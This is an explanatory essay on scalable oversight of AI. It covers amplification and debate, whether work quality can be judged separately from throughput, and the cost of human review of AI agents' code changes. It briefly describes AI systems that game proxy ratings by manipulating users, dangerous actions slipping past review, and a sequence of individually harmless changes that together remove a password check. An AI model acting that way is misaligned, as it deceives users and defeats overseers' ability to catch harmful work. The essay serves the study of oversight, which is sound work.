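# Separating Quality from Throughput in Human Oversight of Superhuman AI Work

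## Supervising work that people cannot check unaided

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities may exceed those of the people in charge of them. The work can be too difficult for a person to check, or there can be too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

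How people should respond depends partly on whether they can treat the problem of quality (how good a single piece of work is) separately from the problem of throughput (how many pieces of work get done, or judged, in a given time). The best-known proposals for overseeing superhuman AI date from 2014 to 2018 and grew out of an ordinary machine learning question about who or what signals to a system that it has done well.

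### Where the training signal comes from

A machine learning system improves at a task by adjusting to a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. Someone has to produce this signal, though textbooks usually take it as given, and a system trained on the wrong signal learns the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists three ways to get a training signal.

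The easiest way to supervise an AI system is with a program that checks its work. A few lines of code can count the score at the end of a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order, and they can do so millions of times. Most useful tasks have no such program, so the next option is for a person to do the task while the system learns to copy them. For example, people sort images into categories or steer a robot arm by hand. The third option is for a person only to judge the system's work. Nobody can easily work a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Each recorded judgment is a label, which developers use to train or test the system.

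*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares tasks people can do to P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and tasks people can judge to NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It adds a harder level above both, where a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is right. Its example is a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program. Someone who sees only the move cannot assess it unless they are roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

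Public transport planning is harder still, because it has no final score. If a city must choose between two designs for a transit system, no program can rank them. A person's snap judgement may be much worse than the best judgement available, and waiting for results provides a new data point only after about ten years. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale". For these tasks, developers tend to use a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system trained hard enough on that proxy may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

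In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write down principles and a model uses them to give feedback on other outputs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. People need to provide far fewer labels, but someone still has to know whether the model applied the principles correctly, and on the transit question that is about as hard as the original problem.

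### Bootstrapping from a weak overseer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, had been looking for a way around this problem since at least 2014. He started with an agent that acts on approval instead of pursuing its own goal. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, he illustrated the idea with a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called Hugh the overseer. The word can also refer to a team, with or without AI help, whose judgement decides whether an AI system's work counts as good.

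Arthur acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, which limits the quality of its decisions to the lesser of their abilities. For example, if Hugh plays chess badly, Arthur will play moves that Hugh likes.

Christiano answered that Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings, so Hugh does not have to give them. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had far more time, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. This imagined Hugh can think in depth about each decision, even if Arthur makes billions of small ones every second. Christiano concluded that the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, the number of decisions doesn't matter in this argument. The remaining question is whether Hugh's considered opinion would be any good.

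Arthur does need some real opinions to learn from. In a note of December 2014, Christiano suggested occasionally asking the real Hugh about a proposed action and training a model on his replies. The same note introduced bootstrapping, in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent. That agent can then oversee a smarter one, and so on until technology rather than the overseer sets the limit. Christiano saw that this required very little extra machinery, because Hugh can ask Arthur for advice when he rates an action. As Arthur improves, the pair become a better overseer, and Arthur learns from better ratings.

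The argument depends heavily on each step being small. Each overseer has to recognise good work slightly above its own level every time, and any mistake it misses becomes part of the next overseer.

In 2015 Christiano applied the same idea to imitation. A system that learns by copying people should become about as good as people, which is safe in some respects but not very useful for superhuman work. He proposed having the system copy a person who has AI assistants, and training the assistants in the same way. A chess player might want one assistant to evaluate moves and another to identify the key considerations, and would then have to demonstrate those jobs as well as the choice of move. He set aside real-time tasks for the time being, because an expert can hardly consult assistants in the middle of one. Making an overseer more capable by adding AI assistants, more time or more people is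 now called amplification.

Christiano acknowledged that examples like chess have a weakness: when a mechanical procedure already finds good moves, involving a human adds little besides expense. A convincing demonstration would need a task where the person contributes something the procedure lacks.

### Iterated amplification

The 2018 paper turned these ideas into a training method. The method rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI stated in its announcement. People must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts, as someone defending a computer network might consider its servers and routers separately. They must also be able to do very small instances of the task themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Decomposition means breaking up a task, or the job of judging it, until each part is small enough for one overseer.

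Write H for the human expert and X for the AI system in training. H together with several copies of X forms a team, which Christiano and colleagues wrote as Amplify^H(X). Training runs four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and names a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H uses the subanswers to write a final answer A, and the system keeps a record of every step.
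2. A second model, H′, trains on these records until it can predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with X to answer a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, and learns to give the final answer directly, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, X learns to answer the harder ones in a single step, and the cycle repeats. The team stays slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning to match it. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

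The team does not have to be efficient. X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy alone, and the copies can work one after another if the task does not allow them to work in parallel. H contributes both know-how and a sense of what matters. To compare the two transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and then split those questions further. To combine the answers, H must decide how to weigh benefits against costs and which risks are acceptable. No outside score settles these questions, so X can learn the goal only from how H divides and recombines the work.

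Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on five toy tasks that were much simpler than transit planning. Each task had a known solution, which they withheld from the system.

| Task | Question | How the question splits | Decompositions requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after the same shuffle of up to 64 items, repeated k times? | Two runs of half as many shuffles, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
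| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable whose definition refers to other variables? | Find the values of the variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which mark belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Find a point nearer the marked one and ask about that | 20,000 |
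| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

The first task shows the mechanism most clearly. Let σ(x) be the position to which one shuffle sends item x, which the system can look up. For two shuffles, H looks up σ(x) and then looks up where the next shuffle sends the result. X learns to answer these two-shuffle questions in one step. For four shuffles, H asks X where two shuffles send x, then where two more send the result, following the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). H answers eight-shuffle questions the same way, using X's answers for four. X learns to answer long questions without ever being given the correct answers to them.

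In these experiments, H was a hand-written program that could split each type of question, so no human supplied the training signal. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, with the correct answers available from the start. Iterated amplification nearly matched supervised learning, using modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Errors built up slightly from level to level, because H and X together get a hard question right only if X gets several easier ones right.

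Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions from H, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more, and they said the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems. The result is best read as evidence that the training loop is stable when the decomposition is right, as it was here by construction.

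### From the proposals to the assumption

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed a few months earlier, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge, and the system that convinces the judge wins. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge could settle a question far beyond their own abilities by ruling on the one small point still in dispute at the end.

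Decomposition has since succeeded mostly as a way to make models more capable. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that handles a text too long for it by calling models on pieces of the text. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), training a model to work this way raised its average score by 12.4 points, and the trained model delegated more often. These performance gains don't show whether a person who sees only the pieces can tell if the whole is good.

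There is much less evidence that the idea works as a method of oversight. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, and according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether amplification or debate works for research tasks without crisp answers. Some researchers want to avoid decomposition altogether. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the case where no single expert can verify the work from end to end. Its method has specialists in different fields identify wrong answers, even if none of them can identify the right one.

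Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any of Christiano's algorithms would work very well, but his objections help show what the programme assumes. An advanced AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than anyone could hire people to evaluate. It might also consider a plan for some future technology in terms that its supervisor has never heard of. Christiano's programme handles the number of plans with a model that predicts the overseer's verdicts, while amplification is supposed to enable the overseer to understand them.

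The remedies work together only if judgments of quality do not depend on how much work is produced or how fast. People must be able to decide what good work looks like on a manageable number of cases, with as much help as they need, and their answer must stay the same when machines produce a million times as much work or produce it a thousand times faster.

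## What it means for a task to split into quality and throughput

Testing that assumption on a real task requires separating four properties of work that people tend to lump together as "scale". Imagine a translation agency whose ten translators each take five hours to translate a document. Its throughput is two documents an hour, and its latency, the time one document takes to arrive, is five hours. If the agency hires ten more translators, throughput doubles but every customer still waits five hours. If it instead replaces the original ten with people who work twice as fast, throughput also doubles, but the wait falls to two and a half hours. Oversight has both properties too, so a team might deliver a thousand verdicts a day while each verdict takes a week.

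Comparing the quality of two translations requires holding the amount, speed and arrangement of all other work fixed. Coordination is how the actions of many workers, or many copies of an AI system, depend on one another. When translators divide a novel by chapter, two versions of a character's name may both be excellent, but the book suffers if chapter 3 uses one and chapter 4 uses the other. Someone who reads only one of those chapters can't find that fault.

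### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though he was classifying minds rather than tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The summary's analogy is a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

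Bostrom's forms don't exactly match the four properties. The collective form combines throughput with coordination. The quality form includes a speed requirement: *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Some requirement like this is hard to avoid. A reader in the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* pointed out that a person can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, very slowly. A quality superintelligence might then be just a radically faster person. The two may well be equivalent given unlimited time, but they are not under a deadline, so a comparison of quality only makes sense if both get the same amount of time.

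Extra workers are also a poor substitute for speed on some tasks. They help only when the task can be split into parts that run in parallel, and communicating with each other takes effort. The reading group gives the example of looking up a single fact on the internet, where someone working at ten times normal speed would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one.

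Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so in the long run they can all do the same things. Wilks (2019) found this an odd conclusion about an intelligence that is merely sped up. Overseers don't need to settle this dispute, because they have to judge the work of a system with the abilities it has now.

### The value claim and the judgement claim

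The assumption that quality and throughput can be separated contains two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The value claim, which is about the work and the world it goes into, is that which work is better does not depend on how much is done, how fast, or in what arrangement. The judgement claim is that an amplified overseer can tell which work is better.

In the AlphaZero chess example, one legal move in a given position is better than another whether the program plays one game or a million, so the value claim holds. The judgement claim fails if the overseer and all their assistants cannot work out why AlphaZero's move is good.

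Consider advice to people at a concert about whether to stand or sit. One person who stands gets a better view, but if the whole audience stands, nobody sees any better than before and everyone's legs hurt. Anyone can see the result in either situation, so the judgement claim holds in both. The value claim fails because the better advice depends on how many people take it.

Amplification helps only with the judgement claim. More time and better assistants may allow an overseer to understand the chess move, but thinking longer about a single spectator won't reveal what happens in a full hall. The overseer could think about the full hall instead, but would need to know in advance how many people will follow the advice, and to judge again whenever that number changes. The value claim is attractive because it would make this unnecessary.

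### The value claim stated formally

Let V(q, n, s, c) be the value of a body of work. Here q is the quality of the items, n is how many are in use, s is the speed at which they arrive and c is how they are coordinated. The task splits if, for any two options q and q′ and any two settings (n, s, c) and (n′, s′, c′),

V(q, n, s, c) ≥ V(q′, n, s, c) exactly when V(q, n′, s′, c′) ≥ V(q′, n′, s′, c′).

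The ranking of the values of q must be the same for every n, s and c, but the gaps between them can vary in size. For example, a good translation can be worth pennies more than a mediocre one when it has one reader, and a fortune more when it has a million.

Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence. They study choices with several conflicting objectives, where often no option is best on every objective, as Keeney and Raiffa (2014) note in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter from a book first published in 1976. In *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, Keeney (1976) formally defines a set of attributes as preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of outcomes that differ only in those attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. Keeney adds that the economist W. M. Gorman had called the same property separability. Fishburn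 and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), trace a closely related condition to work on consumer choice by Sono in 1943 and Leontief in 1947.

Economists use separability to study how households budget. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, divide goods into groups, such as food and clothing. A consumer's preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of bundles within each group ignores what is in the other groups. The consumer's utility then has the form F(f¹(X¹), …, fᵐ(Xᵐ)), where each f scores one group and F increases with every score. The value claim requires this of quality alone, which gives

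V(q, n, s, c) = F(f(q), n, s, c), with F increasing in f(q).

An overseer's labels are supposed to measure the score f(q). If the task splits, the overseer can measure it at whatever scale and speed is most convenient. Otherwise, no such score exists, and labels collected at one scale apply only to that scale.

A household with separable preferences can also divide its decisions. Once it has set a food budget, whoever buys the food can spend it well without knowing what the others are buying. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* describes separability as equivalent to decentralisation. Similarly, one group of people could decide what good AI work is while another decides how much of it to produce.

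When quality has several ingredients, the rate of exchange between them must stay the same at every scale. Suppose summary P scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for readability, and summary Q scores 6 and 7. If a point of accuracy is worth two points of readability, P wins by 20 to 19. If the two are worth the same, Q wins by 13 to 12. So even if accuracy and readability are both desirable at every scale, the ranking can change if the rate of exchange does. Blackorby and colleagues express this requirement with calculus. For accuracy q₁ and readability q₂, the ratio (∂V/∂q₁)/(∂V/∂q₂) must not vary with n, s or c.

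In another respect the condition is quite weak, because separability is what Blackorby and colleagues call "inherently asymmetric". Suppose the value of the work is V = n(q − 3), where n is the number of items and q is their quality. The task splits, because higher quality is better for any positive number of items. But whether more items are better still depends on quality, since adding items raises V when q is 5 and lowers it when q is 2. So even if the standard for quality is the same at every level of output, increasing output can reduce value when quality is low.

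### Judging work in isolation

An overseer usually sees a piece of work by itself, before anyone uses it. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, shows how this can mislead. Less pepper may taste better than more when someone tastes it alone, but two dashes taste better than one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The ranking is the same for every salad, yet opposite to the ranking for pepper alone. Weirich defines separability as agreement between the ranking of the part and the ranking of the whole, because only agreement justifies looking at the part and ignoring the rest. For oversight, this means that the settings in the formal definition have to include the one in which the overseer judges the work, as well as all those in which people use it.

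A well-known argument for a similar kind of independence in the theory of gambling does not apply to pieces of work, because they exist side by side. Fishburn and Wakker quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, who observed that the possible outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. A prize that someone fails to win therefore cannot make the prize they do win more or less useful. Goods that exist together can affect each other's value. Fishburn and Wakker give the example of shoes, where a left shoe is worth more, up to a point, when there are more right shoes.

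Risk creates a further difficulty. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976), Keeney compares a policy that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. Keeney writes that most people prefer the certain loss, even though the expected loss is the same. Suppose a government applies the risky policy to a thousand streams, and the outcome in each is independent. About half of all the fish die under either policy, so someone who cares about the total has little reason to prefer the safe one. But if a single shared cause decides the outcome in every stream, the risky policy could kill all the fish. The ranking of the two policies can therefore depend on the number of streams and whether their outcomes are linked, even though everyone agrees that fewer dead fish is better. For rankings that include gambles, Keeney has a stronger condition,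 utility independence, which work that sometimes fails badly has to meet if it is to split into quality and throughput.

### Stable rankings, rising standards and reversals

Tasks can satisfy the value claim to different degrees. In the best case, the quality ranking and the level of quality that counts as good enough both stay the same however much work is produced. For example, a better proof that a given number is prime is still better if a computer produces a billion other proofs.

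In other cases the ranking is stable, but the standard for acceptable work rises with throughput. Suppose a system that answers medical questions makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 10,000. A clinic that uses it for 100 answers will probably never see a mistake, while a national service that gives ten million answers should expect about 1,000. A system with fewer mistakes is better for both, so an overseer's comparisons between systems remain correct, but a label that only records "acceptable" does not remain correct as use grows. Checking for such rare errors also takes much larger samples. If using no system is an option, the rising standard can reverse the ranking, because the system is better than nothing at the clinic but may be worse than nothing nationally.

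A full rank reversal occurs when the option that is better at small scale or low speed is worse at large scale or high speed. In one example, all n items in use are of the same type, either A or B. Each A is worth 10 − 0.01n and each B is worth 6 − 0.001n. Items of the same type get in each other's way, which lowers the value of each item ten times as much for A as for B.

| Items in use | Value of each A | Value of each B | Total for A | Total for B |
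|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.99 | 5.999 | 9.99 | 5.999 |
| 100 | 9 | 5.9 | 900 | 590 |
| 444 | 5.56 | 5.556 | 2,469 | 2,467 |
| 500 | 5 | 5.5 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | −20 | 3 | −60,000 | 9,000 |

The two types are equal when 10 − 0.01n = 6 − 0.001n, which gives n = 4/0.009, or about 444. A is better below that number and B above it.

An overseer who compares single items will choose A every time, and A is the better single item. Collecting a million such labels only makes the choice look more certain. If a production team then accepts A and looks for the best quantity, it will settle on 500 items, with a total value of 2,500. The overseer and the team could have got 9,000 by choosing 3,000 items of type B, and they missed it only because they decided on type and quantity separately.

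The split still works over part of the range. If there will never be more than 400 items in use, A is the right choice and nobody needs to know the exact number. Keeney similarly thought that independence assumptions in general can be good approximations even where they don't hold precisely. Keeney also suggested using different value functions for different regions, which here would mean one ranking below 444 and another above it. An analyst would need to know roughly where the boundary is to do that, and comparisons of single items contain no information about it.

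### Napoleon on the Mamelukes

Engels's *Anti-Dühring* (1877) gives a much older example, quoting Napoleon on the Mamelukes, the cavalry he fought in Egypt. The Mamelukes were the best horsemen of their time in single combat but had no discipline. The French rode badly but were disciplined. According to Napoleon, two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and 100 Mamelukes were equal to 100 Frenchmen. At 300 a side the French could generally win, and 1,000 Frenchmen "invariably defeated 1,500 Mamelukes". One Mameluke was therefore worth more than one and a half Frenchmen in the smallest fights and less than two thirds of one in the largest.

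These are a general's round numbers about his own army, so they are weak evidence about cavalry but more useful as a test of the definition. If q stands for the type of soldier, this is a rank reversal, with the crossover at around 100 a side. But discipline could count as coordination (c) instead. The French and the Mamelukes would then differ in c as well as q, which breaks the rule that everything except quality must stay fixed. Equally disciplined Mamelukes might have won at every size, and the value claim would then hold.

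The objection is fair, but it doesn't help an overseer much. A commander choosing between the two forces gets horsemanship and discipline together, and an AI developer choosing between two models likewise gets all the habits of the one it picks. Engels explained the reversal by arguing that closed order and planned use take effect only once a detachment reaches a certain minimum size. A judge watching two men fight three would learn a lot about riding and almost nothing about discipline. Redefining quality would preserve the value claim only if the judge could measure discipline in a fight too small for it to matter.

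Engels used the cavalry story to support Hegel's principle that changes in quantity eventually become changes in quality. By quality, Engels meant what kind of thing something is. Water changes in this sense when it boils at 100°C, but nothing becomes better or worse than anything else. The cavalry example is evidence of rank reversals because it compares two options at several sizes, but many other examples in the chapter are not, such as the series of carbon compounds that change from gases to solids as their molecules grow.

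### Why many systems split approximately

The value claim may still hold in many cases despite reversals like these. Almost everything affects everything else to some degree, but people judge parts separately all the time, and it mostly works. The economist Herbert Simon offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

Simon used the example of a safe to illustrate the benefit of working on parts separately. The safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because the dials can be set one at a time.

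Few real systems separate that cleanly, but Simon argued that many are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact weakly with each other. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle is at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

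Mathematically, the building is a table of numbers rᵢⱼ, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for every degree of difference between them. The numbers are large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, and no larger than some small amount ε for cubicles in different rooms. Two results follow for any system of this kind:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
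- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. One thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

Simon's results are about how systems behave and don't directly concern value, but they help explain when the value claim should be roughly true. If most of the effects of a piece of work stay inside its own "room", other work can change its value only slightly, and a clear difference in quality will outweigh that change. In the example of A and B, each additional item shifts the comparison by just 0.009, against an initial gap of 4, so the ranking reverses only once there are more than 444 additional items.

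The approximation can fail in two ways that matter for AI work. First, some interactions take time to appear. An observer who reads the thermometers for only a few hours will conclude that the rooms are independent, but that conclusion will be wrong by the end of the week. A fast system can also make many changes before the slow effects of the first ones appear. Second, interactions can become stronger with crowding. Simon notes that molecules in a thin gas can be treated as independent, but their interactions become significant as the gas gets denser. Small trials resemble the thin gas, so they may understate how strongly pieces of work will interact once there are millions of them.

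Nearly decomposable systems are common in nature and society, though Simon calls them "vanishingly few" among all the systems one can imagine. He recognised exceptions, such as consumer spending, which has strong links to most other sectors of an economy. The Understanding Society blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his picture of social systems significantly incomplete in light of later research on complex adaptive systems.

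Simon expected organisations to be nearly decomposable because each person in them communicates with only a limited number of superiors, subordinates and associates. Departments then act like the walls between rooms. Copies of an AI system need not have that limit, and *Superintelligence 5* lists direct memory sharing among the possible advantages of digital minds. A million copies that read and react to each other's work could be much less decomposable than a human organisation of the same size, unless their developers deliberately limit communication between them.

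## Whether oversight is limited by cost or by understanding

The judgement claim is false if people cannot tell whether a piece of AI work is good, however long they study it. If they can tell, but each review is too expensive to repeat thousands of times a day, the claim is true and the overseer lacks only throughput. More reviewers and faster tools can make up for missing throughput, but they don't help when nobody can understand the work.

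Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that oversight is usually limited by throughput. He observed that people who discuss scalable oversight mostly imagine an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. He thought a more ordinary situation was more central, in which people could eventually understand any one of an AI's actions, but the AI takes too many for them to spend that long on each.

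### The argument for a shortage of throughput

The argument has four premises:

1. People would eventually understand almost any single action if they investigated it for long enough.
2. The developer has to oversee many actions, so the budget for each one is far smaller than the budget of the whole project.
3. Techniques such as AI assistance lower the cost, in human time, of a verdict of a given quality.
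4. People can judge actions one at a time.

Shlegeris states the first three and implies the fourth, since a budget per action makes little sense without it. If all four hold, oversight techniques are mainly useful for making good verdicts cheaper, and only occasionally for making them possible.

The second premise is close to simple arithmetic. A project that spent $100 million only on checking ten million actions would have $10 per action.

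The first premise is more debatable, and Shlegeris defended it only for a certain kind of system. He expected much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He found it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would get past the review it would actually receive, but implausible that it would escape notice if the developer spent the project's entire budget on examining it. He conceded that some actions could be so subtle that overseeing them would cost more than the whole budget. For those actions, there is no practical difference between being unable to afford oversight and being unable to do it.

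On this view, researchers should be able to produce a few labels themselves, slowly and at great expense. Shlegeris compared this to writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Researchers can write them, but each takes so long that they can't quickly test a changed model on a fresh batch.

He also separated two ways in which oversight of a fixed quality can fall short. It may have too little throughput, so the budget doesn't buy enough labels, or too much latency, so the labels arrive too late. Late labels make training less effective when a system learns continuously from its own recent actions. If people review potentially catastrophic actions before they happen, the AI agents also have to wait for the review.

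### Ten thousand code changes a day

Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 changes a day to a company's software, and an expert needs two hours to find out whether a change works and is safe. Reviewing every change would take 20,000 hours a day, or 2,500 experts each working eight hours. The experts understand each change once they have studied it, so the company's only problem is that it has too few experts.

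Hiring 2,500 reviewers would solve the throughput problem but not the latency problem, because each verdict would still take two hours. An agent that can't begin a change until the previous one has passed review would finish at most four in a working day, no matter how many reviewers the company employed.

If an AI assistant cuts the review to five minutes, the daily total falls to about 833 hours, which is work for 104 people. The agent that has to wait for each verdict can then complete up to 96 changes a day, if writing them takes no time.

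Whether the company has lost anything depends on how the assistant saves the reviewer time. It might trace which parts of the program a change affects, run the right tests and show the reviewer the three lines that matter. A five-minute review could then be as good as a two-hour one. But the assistant might instead write a reassuring summary, which the reviewer reads in place of the code. That also saves time, but it makes the verdict worse, and the third premise requires the quality to stay the same.

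The difference can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Suppose ten of the day's changes contain a serious security hole, and neither review ever raises a false alarm. If the two-hour review finds nine of the holes and the five-minute review finds six, the first judges 99.99% of changes correctly and the second 99.96%. But the quicker review lets through four holes a day instead of one, or about 1,100 more in a year. False alarms would add to the cost. If the quick review wrongly flagged 2% of changes and each of those then got the full two hours, the company would need another 50 reviewers.

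To find out which kind of assistant it has, the company must give some changes both reviews and compare the results. Shlegeris called for such research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, and suggested starting with audits of code for hidden backdoors.

### What counts as one action

In the comments on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a reader challenged the fourth premise by asking what it would mean to understand a single action. The reader could not see how anyone would understand an AI's left turn in a maze separately from its plan for the whole maze.

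One reply changed the example from the maze to software. An AI fixing a bug writes code, runs tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change for someone to review. The reviewer can look at everything the AI did, and needs to understand the relevant parts of the program, the tests and the purpose of the change. They need to know how good the fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be. In the maze, it is probably enough to judge where the AI ends up and how long it took, since nobody cares about particular turns and they are unlikely to have harmful side effects.

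The reply defends the premise by having people judge larger units of work. A left turn has no purpose of its own, but a complete route or bug fix does, and a person can ask whether it achieved that purpose. The same commenter accepted that understanding individual actions means breaking work into steps that each have a specific aim, and that people might have to judge breakdowns that an AI proposed.

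Larger units take more work to review, however, so this answer makes the second premise matter more. It also doesn't cover faults that no single unit contains. One change might remove a password check because another part of the program repeats it, and a later change might remove the repeat for the same reason. Each change looks sensible on its own, but together they let anyone use the program without a password. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for work made up of self-contained pieces of moderate size.

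### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer training a system needs only enough labels for the system to learn from, not a verdict on every action. The developer can spend the budget on many cheap labels or on fewer good ones. Shlegeris wanted to know how much very powerful models would learn from each label. If larger models learn more from each one, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. He thought people often neglected this possibility.

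Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off in an early experiment. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B to answer questions with two possible answers, using cheap labels first and then good ones. The cheap labels came from a much smaller model and were often wrong, while the good labels were the correct answers. In imaginary money, each cheap label cost $0.10 and each good label cost $1.

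Across five tasks, the best way to spend the budget fell into three regimes. With $64 or less, the model did best when the whole budget went on cheap labels, because so few good ones would have taught it very little. From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture was best. The cheap labels took the model most of the way towards what they could teach it, and the good ones then corrected it. From $1,024 upwards, good labels alone were best. More detailed results for three of the tasks show the shift:

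| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, a 90% share of cheap labels means roughly half the money went to each kind of label. At $1,025, cheap labels accounted for only about 4% of the spending.

In these experiments, larger models needed fewer labels. On a general knowledge test, 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak, partly because OpenAI's training service differed from their own set-up. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, developers can afford to spend a great deal on each training label.

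The experiment assumes the first premise, because a correct answer could always be bought for a dollar. Its results show how a developer can divide a budget between good and bad verdicts when good ones are available, but they don't apply to tasks where no amount of money can buy a good verdict.

More recently, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to systems already in use. In *READY or Not*, they tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. An agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and a rule determines whether to accept the verdict or send the case to a clinician. They then looked for the cheapest rule that would make the combined system right 76% of the time.

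Two of the agents were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching the target required clinicians to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 audits. The amount of expert review needed therefore depends on how well an agent's errors stand out from the rest of its work, as well as on how many errors it makes. An agent that is confidently wrong needs a lot of review, because the signals that are easy to collect don't show which of its cases need an expert.

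### Judges with AI help

Researchers can test the third premise directly on people. They choose questions with known answers, show people an AI system's work along with some kind of help, and count how often those people reach the right verdict.

The most encouraging results come from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team collected 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini models had written for users, and asked people recruited online whether each was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that could use a search engine. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed.

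When that share was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. As Shlegeris's argument predicts, this was better than either people or the AI achieved alone, and people had to look at only 15% of the sentences.

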